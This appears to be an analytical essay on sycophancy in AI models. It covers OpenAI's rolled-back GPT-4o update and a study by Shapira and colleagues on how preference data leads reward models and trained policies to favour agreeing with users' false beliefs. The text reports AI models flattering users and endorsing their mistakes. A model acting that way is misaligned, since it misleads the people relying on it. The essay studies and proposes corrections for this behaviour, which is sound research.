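The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it used much of the same evidence. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, the training signal and the test will both wrongly favour a flattering model. The expert testers provided a more independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's guidelines as well as their own taste.

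OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late March version OpenAI rolled back to was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the "last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

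OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help, but HH had also done better on daily return visits, a somewhat longer-term measure. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

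### When preferences reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when preference data will produce a reward that favours agreeing with a user's false belief. They consider mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the belief and the other corrects it. If P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair, the bias in the data is

B = average of log[P / (1 − P)] over mixed pairs

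When the Bradley–Terry model can represent the annotators' preferences exactly and has unlimited data, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. If B is positive, a small amount of policy training makes agreement more common.

B can be negative even if annotators usually choose the agreeing answer. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mildly flattering and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% contain dangerous advice and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but

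B = 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

The rare, heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Weak optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly less common.

Stronger optimisation reverses this result. Under the rule for how a trait spreads, setting β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1.35. Training almost eliminates the dangerous answers but makes the mildly flattering ones more common. Agreement therefore rises from 20% to about 25% of answers, although a developer who looked only at average rewards would have predicted a fall.

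If the reward model can't fit the preferences exactly, a positive B no longer guarantees that it scores agreeing answers higher on average. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average. They prove that B predicts the right direction if it is larger than a bound that grows with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

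They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people may prefer answers that match their own mistakes. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings fit this description, but the paper doesn't test the conjecture. The ratings also apply to single answers, so the result about pairs of answers doesn't cover them directly, though the rule for how a policy responds to a given reward does.

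### Testing the analysis

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" They generated 128 answers per prompt, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to be accurate in the rest. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

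The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone as well as the content, and the experiment didn't control for length or warmth. Some prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't really a false belief.

The best-of-N experiment is more convincing because a separate policy wrote its answers without those instructions. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward models had favoured agreement and fell on the others. A published policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

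The proposed correction is the agreement penalty described earlier, which comes to 0.30 points in the example with mild flattery and dangerous advice. Among policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would have produced. Developers can avoid calculating a penalty for every prompt by using a single value that keeps this agreement from increasing on average.

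The penalty requires detecting when the user is wrong and the answer agrees with them. This is difficult when agreement is only implied, and a policy could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty would also have kept whatever sycophancy the March version of GPT-4o already had if training had started from that version.

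### Which links of the loop appeared?

The two accounts cover different parts of the loop between a policy and a reward model:

| Link | Goblins | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| A reward favours the trait | measured | inferred after the release |
| The policy shows the trait more often | measured | observed, but without a published rate |
| The policy's outputs enter later training | found in fine-tuning data | users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers supplied a reward |
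| Those outputs strengthen the trait | inferred | not shown |
| Retraining on them makes a reward model more biased | not shown | not shown |

In the goblin case, OpenAI mentions preference data as a possible route for such habits, but it describes searching only fine-tuning data. The thumbs ratings come closer to the last link because users were judging ChatGPT's own answers. But a change in the weights could explain the flattery even if no signal became more biased over time.

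OpenAI could test the last link by saving its successive reward models and using each one to score the same pairs of answers. The answers in each pair would be identical except that one mentions a goblin or includes a compliment. If retraining on the policy's outputs made the reward models more biased, the score bonus for the goblin or the compliment would grow from one model to the next, and would grow less in a reward model retrained without those outputs.
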